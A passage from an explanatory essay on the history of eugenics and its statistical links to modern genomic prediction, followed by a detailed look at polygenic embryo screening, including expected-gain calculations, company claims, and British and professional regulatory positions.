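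A health service may spend too much on individual predictions and too little on the causes of disease, even if it never blames patients. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommend that the NHS prioritise improving people's environments over providing genomic risk information for the whole population. They would allow AI-powered genomic prediction only where doctors have a clear need for it, and only after Parliament has strengthened protections against discrimination. England's plans for population-wide genomic testing are moving faster than these recommendations allow, and its insurance code is still voluntary.

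## What eugenics was and how it connects to medical prediction

Eugenicists wanted to use predictions to decide who should be born, whereas insurers and employers use them to decide how to treat people who already exist. Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics encouraged people with valued traits to have more children, while negative eugenics discouraged or prevented others from having any. Both required predicting what someone's children would be like, and for several decades some of the ablest statisticians and geneticists worked on such predictions.

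### How eugenicists predicted

Galton compared the heights of parents and their adult children. He found that the children of very tall parents were tall too, but on average closer to the population mean than their parents. He used such data to develop regression and correlation, which measure how well one quantity predicts another. His follower Karl Pearson gave the correlation coefficient its modern form and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London (UCL), a post Galton funded in his will.

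R. A. Fisher, who took over the chair in 1933, had already built the model behind today's polygenic scores. In a 1918 paper, he showed that many inherited factors, each with a small effect, could together produce a smooth range of heights and the correlations between relatives that Galton and Pearson had measured. He also divided a trait's variance by cause, and concluded that the environment contributed very little. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how he worked on the paper in the offices of the Eugenics Education Society, Britain's main eugenics campaign group. For a time the society paid him £100 a year for about a quarter of his working hours.

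Eugenicists in the United States relied more on family pedigrees. The psychologist Henry Goddard sent fieldworkers to ask about the relatives of children at an institution in New Jersey. He charted which relatives were "feeble-minded", a vague label that doctors and officials of the time applied to people they considered unintelligent or unruly. The charts seemed to show that the condition came from a single recessive gene, so a child would need two copies of the harmful version to have it. Researchers later showed that Goddard had embellished and fabricated evidence.

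Goddard also brought the intelligence test to the United States. Alfred Binet had designed it in France in 1905 to find pupils who needed extra teaching. Goddard used much the same test to grade people for institutions, so a low score could now lead to confinement instead of help. He proposed the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve.

### The arithmetic of sterilisation

In 1917, the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated what sterilisation could achieve if Goddard was right. Let q be the frequency of the harmful version of the gene. If people choose partners without regard to it, a share q² of the population has the condition and 2q(1 − q) are healthy carriers. If nobody with the condition has children, the frequency in the next generation is:

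q′ = q ÷ (1 + q)

If 3 people in 1,000 have the condition, q is about 0.055 and there are about 35 carriers for every affected person. Sterilising everyone affected would lower the rate only from 3.0 to 2.7 per 1,000 in one generation, because most copies of the gene are in carriers. Punnett estimated that reaching 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. He was a committed eugenicist, so he concluded that society would have to find the carriers and limit their reproduction too.

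Fisher replied in 1924 that sterilisation would cut the rate by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. The same formula gives these figures if 1 person in 100 has the condition. He added that the rate would fall even faster because feeble-minded people tended to marry within the lowest social class, which concentrated the condition in fewer families.

The Eugenics Society (formerly the Eugenics Education Society) distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article, but Parliament rejected its bill for voluntary sterilisation in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire (2025) found in *Defective data* that the society then changed its argument. It had promised to reduce inherited defect, but now it complained that the rich could obtain an operation the poor could not.

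Feeble-mindedness was not a single disorder with a single gene, so neither Punnett's nor Fisher's calculation could predict the effects of a sterilisation law, although each result follows from its assumptions.

### Sterilisation as public health

Many doctors saw eugenics as a branch of public health. *A State Society for Eugenics* (1913) records that the Texas State Society of Social Hygiene added "and Eugenics" to its name. The medical article *To the Rescue* (1915) praised a railway magnate's widow for offering her fortune to eugenics, calling her gift a "work of love" greater than Rockefeller's support for research. The supervisory board included William Welch, a leading pathologist at Johns Hopkins.

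Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. *Kallmann Syndrome* describes the influence of Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who drafted a model law for other states and whose proposals also influenced the Nazis. Eugenicists' candidates for sterilisation included people who were blind, deaf, epileptic, alcoholic or simply poor.

The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, by eight votes to one. Carrie Buck was a young woman whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. The state argued that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient. A social worker testified that the baby, then about seven months old, did not look quite normal, but the girl later made her school's honour roll.

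Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He reasoned that a state's public health power to compel vaccination also allowed it to compel sterilisation. Virginia's legislators had also argued that sterilisation would save money, because sterilised patients could leave the institution and support themselves. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision.

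| Place | Period | People sterilised | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (about 30 states) | 1907 to the 1970s | More than 60,000, about a third of them in California | Usually not required |
| Alberta, Canada | 1928 to 1972 | About 2,800 | Often not required |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | About 63,000, mostly women | Mixed: some asked for the operation, some agreed under pressure and some had no choice |
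| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | About 400,000 | Not required |

Sweden was a democracy with a growing welfare state, and some of its officials saw sterilisation as a way to limit how many people would depend on public support. Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway passed similar laws, and *Race biology* notes that victims of these policies have since received compensation. Swedish women sometimes had to agree to sterilisation before they could leave an institution or have an abortion, so their signed consent is poor evidence that they were willing.

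### Sterilisation and killing in Germany

The Nazi government's sterilisation law came into force in January 1934. It required doctors to report patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness and "congenital feeble-mindedness". Special courts, each made up of two doctors and a judge, then decided whether to order the operation.

In 1939 the Nazi regime began to kill disabled people. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* traces the idea to 1920, when the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding argued for destroying "life unworthy of life". Institutions filled in a form for each patient, giving the diagnosis, length of stay and capacity for work. Medical assessors, who usually had not met the patient, marked on the form whether the patient should live or die.

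By August 1941 the programme had murdered about 70,000 people in gas chambers. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation after that. One of the programme's statisticians calculated that the first 70,000 deaths would save the state about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. The death camps later used staff and methods from the programme. The murder of six million Jews had older roots in antisemitism, but the perpetrators drew on eugenics to describe it in medical terms.

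### What changed after 1945

According to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023), public support for eugenics collapsed after the Second World War, when people learned how American policies had inspired Nazi crimes. Resta and Paul (2023) dispute this in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*. American states continued to sterilise people for decades, and prominent scientists still argued for controlling reproduction. In 1949 the geneticist H. J. Muller, then the society's president, proposed that the 3 per cent of people with the most harmful mutations should voluntarily have no children.

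Fisher did not change his mind either. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist with Nazi ties, in which he praised the Nazis' wish to improve the German population by eliminating "manifest defectives".

His successor at UCL, the doctor Lionel Penrose, opposed eugenics and redirected the laboratory towards medical research. He renamed its journal from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and the department had dropped "Eugenics" from its name by 1963. *What Makes a Good Theory* asks whether such renaming helps to hide the history. Penrose changed the work as well, but elsewhere people often changed only the words and continued the practice.

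Scientific bodies were slow to examine their part in eugenics. *Historical awareness and historical responsibility in German human genetics* describes statements from 1989 and 2007 in which Germany's human genetics society rejected eugenic uses of its methods and accepted a special responsibility to prevent their return. Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists* reported that the 2020 report of a UCL inquiry recommended an apology and new names for buildings that honoured eugenicists. UCL apologised in January 2021.

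The American Society of Human Genetics apologised in January 2023 for its early leaders' support for eugenics and for its later silence when others used genetics to justify racism (*ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research*, 2023). Nine of those leaders held senior posts in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while president of the genetics society, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*.

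Britain's Genetical Society also declined to speak out. In 1934 a member wanted it to rebut Nazi claims about Jewish "blood", but the members voted ten to five against allowing their committee to comment on heredity in the press. The society has since invited Aylward and colleagues to examine this history, and they argue that it now has a duty to speak out.

Resta and Paul welcome the American apology, but object that the society's report presents Muller only as a critic of eugenics. Muller attacked the racism and class prejudice in eugenics, but he also had no doubt that "imbeciles" should be sterilised. Many geneticists of his generation both criticised eugenics and supported some version of it.

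### Statistical tools with a eugenic origin

Critics connect present-day medicine to eugenics through its statistical tools, its ranking of people, its treatment of social disadvantage as inherited, and its promise to save the state money. The statistical link is the easiest to document. A polygenic score adds up small genetic effects, as Fisher's model did, and R squared is another way of dividing up variance.

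The historian Bernard Norton and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Aylward and colleagues discuss, argued that eugenic aims also shaped the content of Fisher's science. In their reading, the 1918 paper gave the environment such a small role that selective reproduction looked like the only way to improve a population. *What Makes a Good Theory* raises the possibility that fields which use statistics and AI uncritically could repeat past harms.

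But the origin of a method does not settle whether it is accurate or harmful, and Penrose used Fisher's own methods against eugenics. One of his points was that brothers and sisters share a home as well as genes. In a simplified model:

correlation between siblings = ½ × (share of variance due to genes) + (share due to the shared home)

One would expect a correlation of 0.5 if genes explained all the variation, but also if genes explained 40 per cent and the shared home 30 per cent. Penrose had also studied 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and found many causes of mental disability, some genetic and some environmental. He concluded that a slight improvement in living conditions could outweigh any effect of differences in birth rates.

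Using statistical tools does not commit researchers to eugenics. Researchers now use correlation to expose bias, as Ding and colleagues did when they showed that polygenic scores lose accuracy with genetic distance. The risk comes from the assumptions behind a particular use, such as the assumption that a model can leave out housing and income. That risk is a reason to collect better data and check the results, regardless of Fisher's support for eugenics.

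### Ranking people by predicted worth

Goddard's mental ages and the Nazi assessors' forms both reduced a person to a grade that determined what happened to them. Health systems also rank people by a single number and act when it crosses a threshold, sometimes before anyone has examined the patient. Manzini and Lee (2023), in *Current and emerging capabilities of AI-powered genomics*, warn that an algorithm trained to meet cost-efficiency standards may recommend against treating one patient because others are more likely to benefit. Such an algorithm could repeatedly rank a disabled patient with a shorter life expectancy below others.

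However, doctors have to rank patients whenever they cannot treat everyone at once. An emergency department treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle because the need is greater, not because it values the second patient less. Ranking by need gives the most help to people in the worst condition, whereas eugenicists took rights away from the people they ranked lowest. Binet's test was used first to help people with low scores and later to take away their rights, which suggests that the wrong lay in what officials did with a low score.

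Predicting a patient's risk of kidney failure in order to refer them sooner implies nothing about their worth. A prediction of earnings or productivity comes much closer to the eugenic grades if it is used to decide who receives care. The spending label that Obermeyer and colleagues studied falls in between, because it ranked patients partly by what the health system had been willing to spend on people like them. That was discrimination but not eugenics, since nobody was trying to influence who was born.

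### Social disadvantage treated as inherited

Punnett wrote in 1905 that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it helps the pupil but cannot improve the next generation. Eugenicists saw that poverty, alcoholism and prostitution ran in families and often took this as proof of bad heredity, although families also pass on their circumstances.

The same inference is still tempting. Manzini and Lee review "social genomics", which uses genetic data to predict outcomes such as school results and income. Critics of the field fear that it will lead people to see inequality as genetic and social programmes as futile. Bird and Carlson, in *Typological thinking in human genomics research*, describe writers who already use polygenic scores to explain differences between racial groups, although the scores partly reflect environment.

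Defenders of social genomics reasonably argue that ignoring genes would make research on social causes less accurate. Manzini and Lee report that researchers can use a genetic score as a control, to measure more precisely what schools or family income contribute. A score might also help parents obtain extra support for a child with a learning difficulty.

A condition with an inherited cause can still be treatable. Phenylketonuria, a recessive disorder, is caused by a single gene, as Goddard thought feeble-mindedness was. The body cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, and without treatment this causes severe intellectual disability. Penrose studied patients with the disorder in the 1930s. Since the 1950s, doctors have been able to prevent most of the damage with a special diet from infancy.

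This link has the most support of the four, because better genetic technology does not remove the error. A larger study estimates each variant's weight more precisely, but the weight may still include the effects of poverty that families pass on. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing siblings, who grow up in much the same circumstances. Scores for educational attainment predict considerably less well between siblings than between strangers, so they partly measure family background.

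### Prevention that saves the state money

Arguments about cost continued after the sterilisation laws ended. Resta and Paul note that people once commonly justified prenatal testing by the money saved when fewer disabled people were born. Until the 1980s, most studies of genetic counselling measured its success by its effect on the number of disabled people or on clients' decisions about having children, rather than by whether it had helped the clients.

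An invented example shows why this is troubling. Suppose a health service tests 10,000 pregnancies at £200 each and finds 20 with a disabling condition that costs the state £500,000 over a lifetime. The programme costs £2 million, so it pays for itself only if at least four couples end the pregnancy. If 15 do, the service saves £5.5 million. Nobody has coerced the parents, but the service now has a financial interest in what they decide, which may affect how its staff describe the condition.

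Counting costs also has a defence, because a health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments. Vaccines and blood pressure drugs can save money by keeping people well. In 1934, Penrose himself argued that better living conditions would prevent tuberculosis more efficiently and humanely than sterilising people susceptible to it.

Medical prediction is strongly linked to eugenics when a health service counts the prevented births of disabled people as savings, since the service saves money only because the person who would have needed care is never born. The link is weak when the service counts illness prevented in living patients, such as a stroke, because those patients benefit. *Rare disease genomics and justice* identifies a similar historical wrong, in which governments put "population health" above the interests of individuals and families. A health service can avoid the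 link to eugenics in prenatal testing by leaving prevented births out of its calculations. It would then value accurate information equally whether parents continue the pregnancy or end it.

### "Liberal" eugenics by private choice

Parents who use genetic tests generally want a healthy child and have no plan for the population. In 2004 the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued for a "liberal" eugenics based on such private choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) explains how its defenders distinguish it from the old kind: parents decide without state coercion, they may follow different ideas of a good life, and the science is better. Agar and his allies think the old eugenics was wrong because it lacked these features, not because it sought healthier or more capable children.

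According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Eugenics*, Agar also finds no moral difference between shaping children genetically and shaping them through schools and music lessons, as parents already do. But he thinks parents should not narrow the range of lives open to a child, and he would not let them choose lighter skin to spare a child from racism, because that would reinforce the racism.

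Julian Savulescu and John Harris go further and argue that parents have a moral duty to choose better prospects for their children. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence holds that parents who can select among embryos should pick the one with the best expected life. He opposes legal compulsion but would allow the state to use education and persuasion. Robert Sparrow, a critic of liberal eugenics, replies that such state incentives and health campaigns would bring back much of the old eugenics. He also asks why the duty would stop at a couple's own embryos, since a donated one might have better prospects.

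Other critics think coercion was not the only thing wrong with eugenics. Jürgen Habermas sees a danger in one person fixing another's nature in advance. A child can argue with her parents about piano lessons and quit, but she cannot argue with a genetic choice they made before her birth. Michael Sandel objects to the drive for mastery. He fears that parents who design a child will lose the ability to welcome whatever child they have.

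Defenders answer that a genetic tendency towards athletics does not force anyone to become an athlete, and that medicine also seeks mastery over nature. Habermas's and Sandel's objections are also stronger against editing genes than against selecting among embryos. Selection does not alter a child's nature, because if the parents had chosen another embryo, the child they have would not exist. Sandel's worry about parents' attitudes still applies to selection, though it is hard to test.

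The sociologist Troy Duster worried that parents who face the same prejudices and pressures may make the same private choices, and that a trait or a group of people may then become rare without any government order. Disability critics make a related objection. Adrienne Asch distinguished between a woman who does not want any child now and one who wants a child but rejects this one because of a single trait. Marsha Saxton argued that the message of selection to disabled people is that it would be better not to exist than to live as they do.

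Defenders of selection reply that parents can value disabled people while hoping that their own child will not have a disability. This is true of many parents, and calling all selection eugenic would put a couple who want to avoid Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, in the same category as Laughlin. But the reply does not answer Duster's argument, which does not depend on what any one couple intends. Chris Kaposy, who supports abortion rights, thinks that many decisions to end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome are based on misinformation and bias. He wants parents to receive a fuller account of life with the condition, but does not propose to restrict their choice.

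Coercion made eugenics far more cruel, but history also makes it hard to define eugenics by coercion alone. The Eugenics Society campaigned for voluntary sterilisation, and Muller wanted women to choose sperm from men of outstanding ability. Both regarded their proposals as eugenics.

The liberal defence therefore depends on how free parents' choices are in practice. This question already arises for couples who rank their IVF embryos by polygenic score. A couple may legally choose an embryo with a high predicted risk of disability, but they are less free to do so if they cannot insure the child or expect no help with the cost of care.

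## Ranking embryos by predicted disease and traits

IVF often produces several embryos, and couples must decide which one to transfer to the womb first. Embryologists usually recommend the one that looks healthiest under a microscope. Since 2019, companies in the United States have offered polygenic embryo screening, which ranks embryos by their polygenic scores. Clinical documents call it PGT-P, short for preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders.

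Older embryo tests look for a specific fault, such as an extra chromosome or the variant that causes Huntington's disease. Polygenic screening can only suggest which embryo has a lower risk of common conditions such as diabetes or heart disease.

### From biopsy to ranking

About five days after fertilisation, an embryologist removes five to ten cells from the embryo's outer layer, which later forms the placenta. The cells hold too little DNA to read directly, so the laboratory copies the whole genome many times before reading it with a genotyping array or a sequencer.

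Copying DNA from so few cells leaves gaps and errors, which laboratories can repair with DNA from the parents. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on long stretches of one or the other. Once the laboratory knows which stretches the embryo inherited, it can fill in missing variants from the parent's genome. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on embryos from a hospital in Changsha, China.

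The laboratory sets aside embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes or a known single-gene disease. For each of the others, the company adds up the weighted variants as it would for an adult, adjusts the result for ancestry and converts it into a percentile or a lifetime risk. Parents may then have to weigh a lower risk of cancer in one embryo against a lower risk of heart disease in another. Some companies also combine the disease risks into a single health score. If the first embryo does not lead to a birth, the clinic transfers the next embryo in the ranking.

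Companies use machine learning mainly to set the weights of genetic variants. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (Raben, Lello and colleagues, 2021), whose authors included a founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, describes a method that sets most of these weights to zero. It reports that neural networks had shown no consistent advantage over this method.

### The gain from choosing the best of n embryos

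Scores differ less among embryos from one couple than among unrelated people. Each embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores, which all the embryos share, plus a random part that depends on which half of each parent's DNA it received. If the parents' scores are uncorrelated, the random part has half the score's variance in the population, as Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) explain in *PEStimate*, their paper on a free risk calculator. So if a score explains a share R² of the variance in a trait with standard deviation σ, predictions for sibling embryos have a standard deviation of σ × √(R² ÷ 2).

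The other ingredient is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. Call this Eₙ. In standard deviations, it is 0 for one draw, 0.564 for two, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. Compared with picking an embryo at random:

expected gain = Eₙ × σ × √(R² ÷ 2)

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos with an R² of 0.05 gives an expected gain of 1.163 × 15 × 0.158, or about 2.8 points. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated gains of about 2.5 points for IQ and 2.5 centimetres for height in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They also found that in most large families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

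Each additional embryo helps less. The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that choosing among ten embryos might add ten months of schooling, and that adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos.

The formula also relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, that the parents resemble the people the score was trained on, and that any embryo would become a baby if transferred.

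| Situation | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Five embryos, R² of 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Ten embryos | 3.6 |
| Two embryos | 1.3 |
| Five embryos, score's effect a quarter weaker between siblings | 2.1 |
| Five embryos, R² of 0.01 because of the parents' ancestry | 1.2 |
| Five embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth | 1.6 |
| Five embryos, with all three of these problems | 0.5 |

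A polygenic score can predict less well between siblings because it partly measures family background, which siblings share. An R² of 0.01 is a fifth of the original 0.05, which is roughly the average drop reported when scores developed in European populations are used in African populations. The gain from selecting an embryo falls less steeply than R² because it depends on the square root of R².

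If an embryo transfer fails, the parents may end up with their second or third choice. Klausner and colleagues were the first to include failed transfers in a model of disease screening. They proved that earlier calculations had overstated the benefit, even those that used the average number of births instead of the number of embryos.

### How a small shift can prevent a large share of cases

Choosing among embryos might raise IQ by only two or three points, while companies advertise cuts of a third or more in the risk of some diseases. A similarly small genetic shift can produce both figures. Geneticists often assume that each person has an underlying liability to a disease, made up of genes, environment and chance, and falls ill if it exceeds a threshold. In this model, liability follows a bell curve, so many of those affected are only just above the threshold, and a small reduction would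 bring them below it.

With five embryos and a score that has an R² of 0.05, choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces disease liability by 0.18 standard deviations. That cuts a risk of 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent to about 15 per cent. The relative reduction is larger for the rare disease (about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent), but screening prevents twelve times as many cases of the common one.

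How much screening lowers disease risk depends heavily on how the embryo is chosen. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods for a couple with five embryos and a polygenic score with an R² of 0.10. Avoiding only embryos in the top 2 per cent of risk lowered the chance of disease by less than a tenth, because most people who fall ill do not have extreme scores. Picking the embryo with the lowest score roughly halved the risk for diseases that affect up to 5 per cent of people.

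A relative reduction in risk can be misleading when a disease is rare, as type 1 diabetes is. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, cites an estimated 35 per cent reduction in risk for parents of European ancestry. Only 0.34 per cent of people in the United States have the disease, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. About 830 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case.

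The benefit can be much larger for a family already at high risk. The first three rows below are worked examples by Klausner and colleagues, which either allow for failed transfers or count only embryos that would lead to a birth.

| Family | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Couples screened per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent has schizophrenia; lowest-risk embryo of about four | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 |
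| A child has type 1 diabetes and both parents have high scores; lowest-risk embryo of five | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 |
| Heart disease, no known family history; only the top 10% of scores excluded | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 |
| Type 1 diabetes, general population (ASRM's example) | 0.34% | 0.22% | About 830 |

Gusev objects that a diagnostic threshold can exaggerate the benefit of choosing among embryos. In his simulation of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40, choosing among ten embryos cut the risk by about 45 per cent. But a typical person who avoided the diagnosis had an index of 40 instead of 41 and nearly all the same health problems. The objection does not apply to cancer, which a person either has or does not have. It may apply to schizophrenia, which some geneticists see as the severe end of a continuum. If they are right, selection would make many cases milder without preventing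 them.

### What the companies sell and claim

Four American companies dominate the market. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a July 2025 survey of the industry on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares their products. Its author favours the technology, has used two of the companies' products, and began the essay after Herasight asked for coverage of its research.

In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score. In 2025 it charged $3,250 to screen five embryos and advertised a cut in the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from about 30 to 20 per cent. Orchid entered the market in 2023 with whole genome sequencing, which can also detect mutations that neither parent carries. Both companies limited their reports to health. Genomic Prediction at first offered to screen for intellectual disability but stopped, and its founder Stephen Hsu called traits such as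 height and cognitive ability too controversial.

Nucleus broke with that restraint in June 2025, when it let customers forward their data from Genomic Prediction and receive predictions of IQ, height, eye colour and handedness for a total of about $9,000. By December 2026 it offered screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as such traits, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Herasight launched in July 2025 with scores for 17 diseases, height, body mass and IQ. In the blog's examples, its service costs $53,250.

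| Company | What customers can rank embryos by | Evidence from siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Diseases, combined health score | Published; effects about a quarter weaker, with wide margins of error |
| Orchid | Diseases | Published for seven scores; no significant loss |
| Nucleus | Diseases, IQ, height, body mass, eye and hair colour | Preprint on nine disease scores |
| Herasight | Diseases, longevity index, IQ, height, body mass | Preprints on disease and IQ scores; little loss |

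Herasight has published the most detailed evidence. Its paper *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (2025) reports that 16 of its 17 disease scores predicted as well between siblings as between strangers. The best score, for type 2 diabetes, had an R² of 0.21. If both parents have the disease, choosing among ten embryos should lower the child's absolute risk by 12 to 20 percentage points. That is a large benefit, but few couples both have type 2 diabetes, and few of those who do will have ten embryos.

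Herasight's IQ score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a UK Biobank reasoning test, and its effect was only about 12 per cent weaker between siblings, according to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. Putting these results into the formula gives a gain of about 4.4 points from five embryos, so the 2019 estimate of 2.5 points is out of date. Herasight's own calculator gave 5.3 to 5.9 points, probably because it also corrected for error in the short test. Even this higher gain is smaller than the typical difference between one person's results on IQ tests taken a month apart, which Gusev puts at eight points.

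Nucleus's claim is harder to believe. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the top-ranked embryo would be only about seven points above a random one. Even that gain would require the score to explain about 19 per cent of the variance in IQ between siblings. Gusev used 14 per cent, a figure from a large sibling study, as the upper limit for any such score, though error in the IQ tests may have lowered that figure.

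Herasight had already accused Nucleus of inflating its accuracy. According to the blog, Nucleus's score for attention deficit disorder used 12 variants and implied an R² of 3 to 6 per cent, whereas the leading academic score used 2.3 million variants and reached about 1 per cent. Nucleus also advertised screening for spinal muscular atrophy, but its gene list omitted the gene responsible for 95 per cent of cases. Three months later, a team that included Nucleus's founder released *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), which tested scores for disease but not for IQ.

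Disputes between competing screening companies have exposed errors that no regulator was looking for, although competitors have an interest in criticising each other. Klausner and colleagues, who do not sell screening, found faults in all the companies' public calculators they examined. Genomic Prediction's calculator overstated the benefit because it was based on unrelated people, who differ more than siblings do. It also assumed, as did Orchid's and Herasight's, that every transferred embryo would become a baby.

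### Tests by people who do not sell the scores

Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested a breast cancer score designed for East Asian women on 74 patients and 110 of their unaffected sisters. The score had an AUC of only 0.60. They then applied it to 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles in which couples were trying to avoid a single-gene disease. Such couples are often fertile, so they tend to have more embryos than other patients, yet only 55 per cent of cycles produced at least three embryos suitable for transfer.

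The team simulated choosing the embryo with the lowest cancer score instead of the one that looked healthiest. The chosen embryo's score was 12 percentiles lower on average, or 10 after excluding embryos with abnormal chromosomes. The score predicts cancer so weakly that a move from, say, the 50th to the 38th percentile changes a woman's risk very little. The parents' scores mattered more than the choice between embryos. When both parents had high scores, 71 per cent of their embryos did too.

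Embryo screening is least useful to people who already need IVF, because they tend to have too few embryos to choose from. Ralph Porneso, a genetics researcher at the University of Oslo, considers five the minimum for a useful ranking. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) puts the average R² of current scores at about 10 per cent, but accepts that selecting an embryo with a strongly predictive score could lower the risk of type 2 diabetes by as much as 15 per cent. He adds that the involvement of respected geneticists in some of the screening companies has split the field.

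Ancestry affects how well embryo screening works for disease, as it does for IQ. According to data Herasight gave the blog, a European couple with five embryos and no family history could cut their child's relative risk of type 2 diabetes by 47 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for an African couple. Herasight deserves credit for publishing the gap, but the African couple would pay the same price for a much smaller benefit.

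No study has followed screened embryos into middle age. People with type 2 diabetes are diagnosed at about 45 on average, and the first child selected by polygenic score will reach that age in the 2060s. Sibling studies are a reasonable substitute because siblings differ genetically in the same way as embryos from the same parents. But these studies cannot show how well scores derived from adults born in the 1950s will work for children born now. Those children will eat differently and take different drugs, and diabetes may be easy to treat in their lifetimes.

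### Why professional bodies advise against it

ASRM concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening at present and that researchers should study it only under an ethics board's supervision. Its reasons included the low accuracy of the scores and the lack of data on non-European patients. It was also concerned that patients might go through extra IVF cycles in search of a better embryo, or hesitate to transfer the healthy ones they have. ASRM rejected selection for height, intelligence or eye colour as outside the scope of reproductive medicine and did not discuss it further. The opinion advises doctors but has no legal force, so American clinics can still work with the companies.

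European societies reached the same view earlier. The European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unproven and unethical in 2021. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) supported that position and described the scores' clinical usefulness as "low to non-existent". ESHRE argued that excluding embryos with very high scores can achieve little, that sibling embryos' risks largely overlap, that the scores do not account for environment, and that selecting against one disease may raise the risk of another.

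Some of these arguments support caution only weakly. Lencz and colleagues confirmed that excluding embryos with high scores achieves little, but companies mostly rank embryos, which works better. Selection can also raise the risk of other diseases. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that selecting for education would increase the risk of bipolar disorder. But the risks of most diseases that share genetic causes rise and fall together, so selecting against one usually lowers the others or leaves them unchanged. Better reasons for caution are the lack of evidence from selected children who have grown up, the small number of embryos to choose from, and the ease of misreading relative risks.

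### British patients who send embryo data abroad

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act permits embryo testing only for listed purposes, such as avoiding a serious condition that runs in the family. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening serves none of these purposes. But clinics may test embryos for abnormal chromosomes, and the newest versions of that test often sequence the whole genome. The Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, reported in December 2025 that some patients had obtained these data, sent them to American companies for scoring and then asked their clinic to transfer a particular embryo.

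In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, Peter Thompson, chief executive of the HFEA, the UK fertility regulator, explains that every clinic's licence forbids the transfer of an embryo that has undergone a genetic test the HFEA has not authorised, even if the analysis is done abroad. A doctor who follows a patient's preference based on polygenic scores acts unlawfully and faces regulatory action.

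Thompson also rejects the claim that patients can demand the data. In the HFEA's view, embryo data that cannot lawfully guide treatment in Britain is not the patient's personal data, so data protection law gives patients no right to see it. Patients might reply that an embryo made from their own egg and sperm gets all its DNA from them, so its genome also reveals something about theirs. Thompson cites no court decision on the question.

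Enforcement is difficult because patients do not have to explain why they prefer one embryo. Cristina Hickman, the founder of the London clinic that raised the problem, doubts that a judge would make a patient accept embryo three when she had asked for embryo one. Couples can also have the whole treatment abroad. The ban therefore stops British clinics from advertising and selling the service, but it cannot stop couples who can pay for help elsewhere. Ilic (2026) points out in *Embryo testing* that laboratories can now obtain more information about embryos than is clinically useful, and clinics will have to keep deciding what to do with it.

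### Parental choice and fewer diseases

Supporters of ranking embryos appeal to reproductive autonomy. The state normally leaves decisions about having children to the parents and needs a good reason to interfere, usually harm to someone else. Haining and colleagues find little such harm when a couple is already having IVF and testing the embryos, since the score needs no further procedure. It is also hard to argue that selection harms a child who would otherwise not exist.

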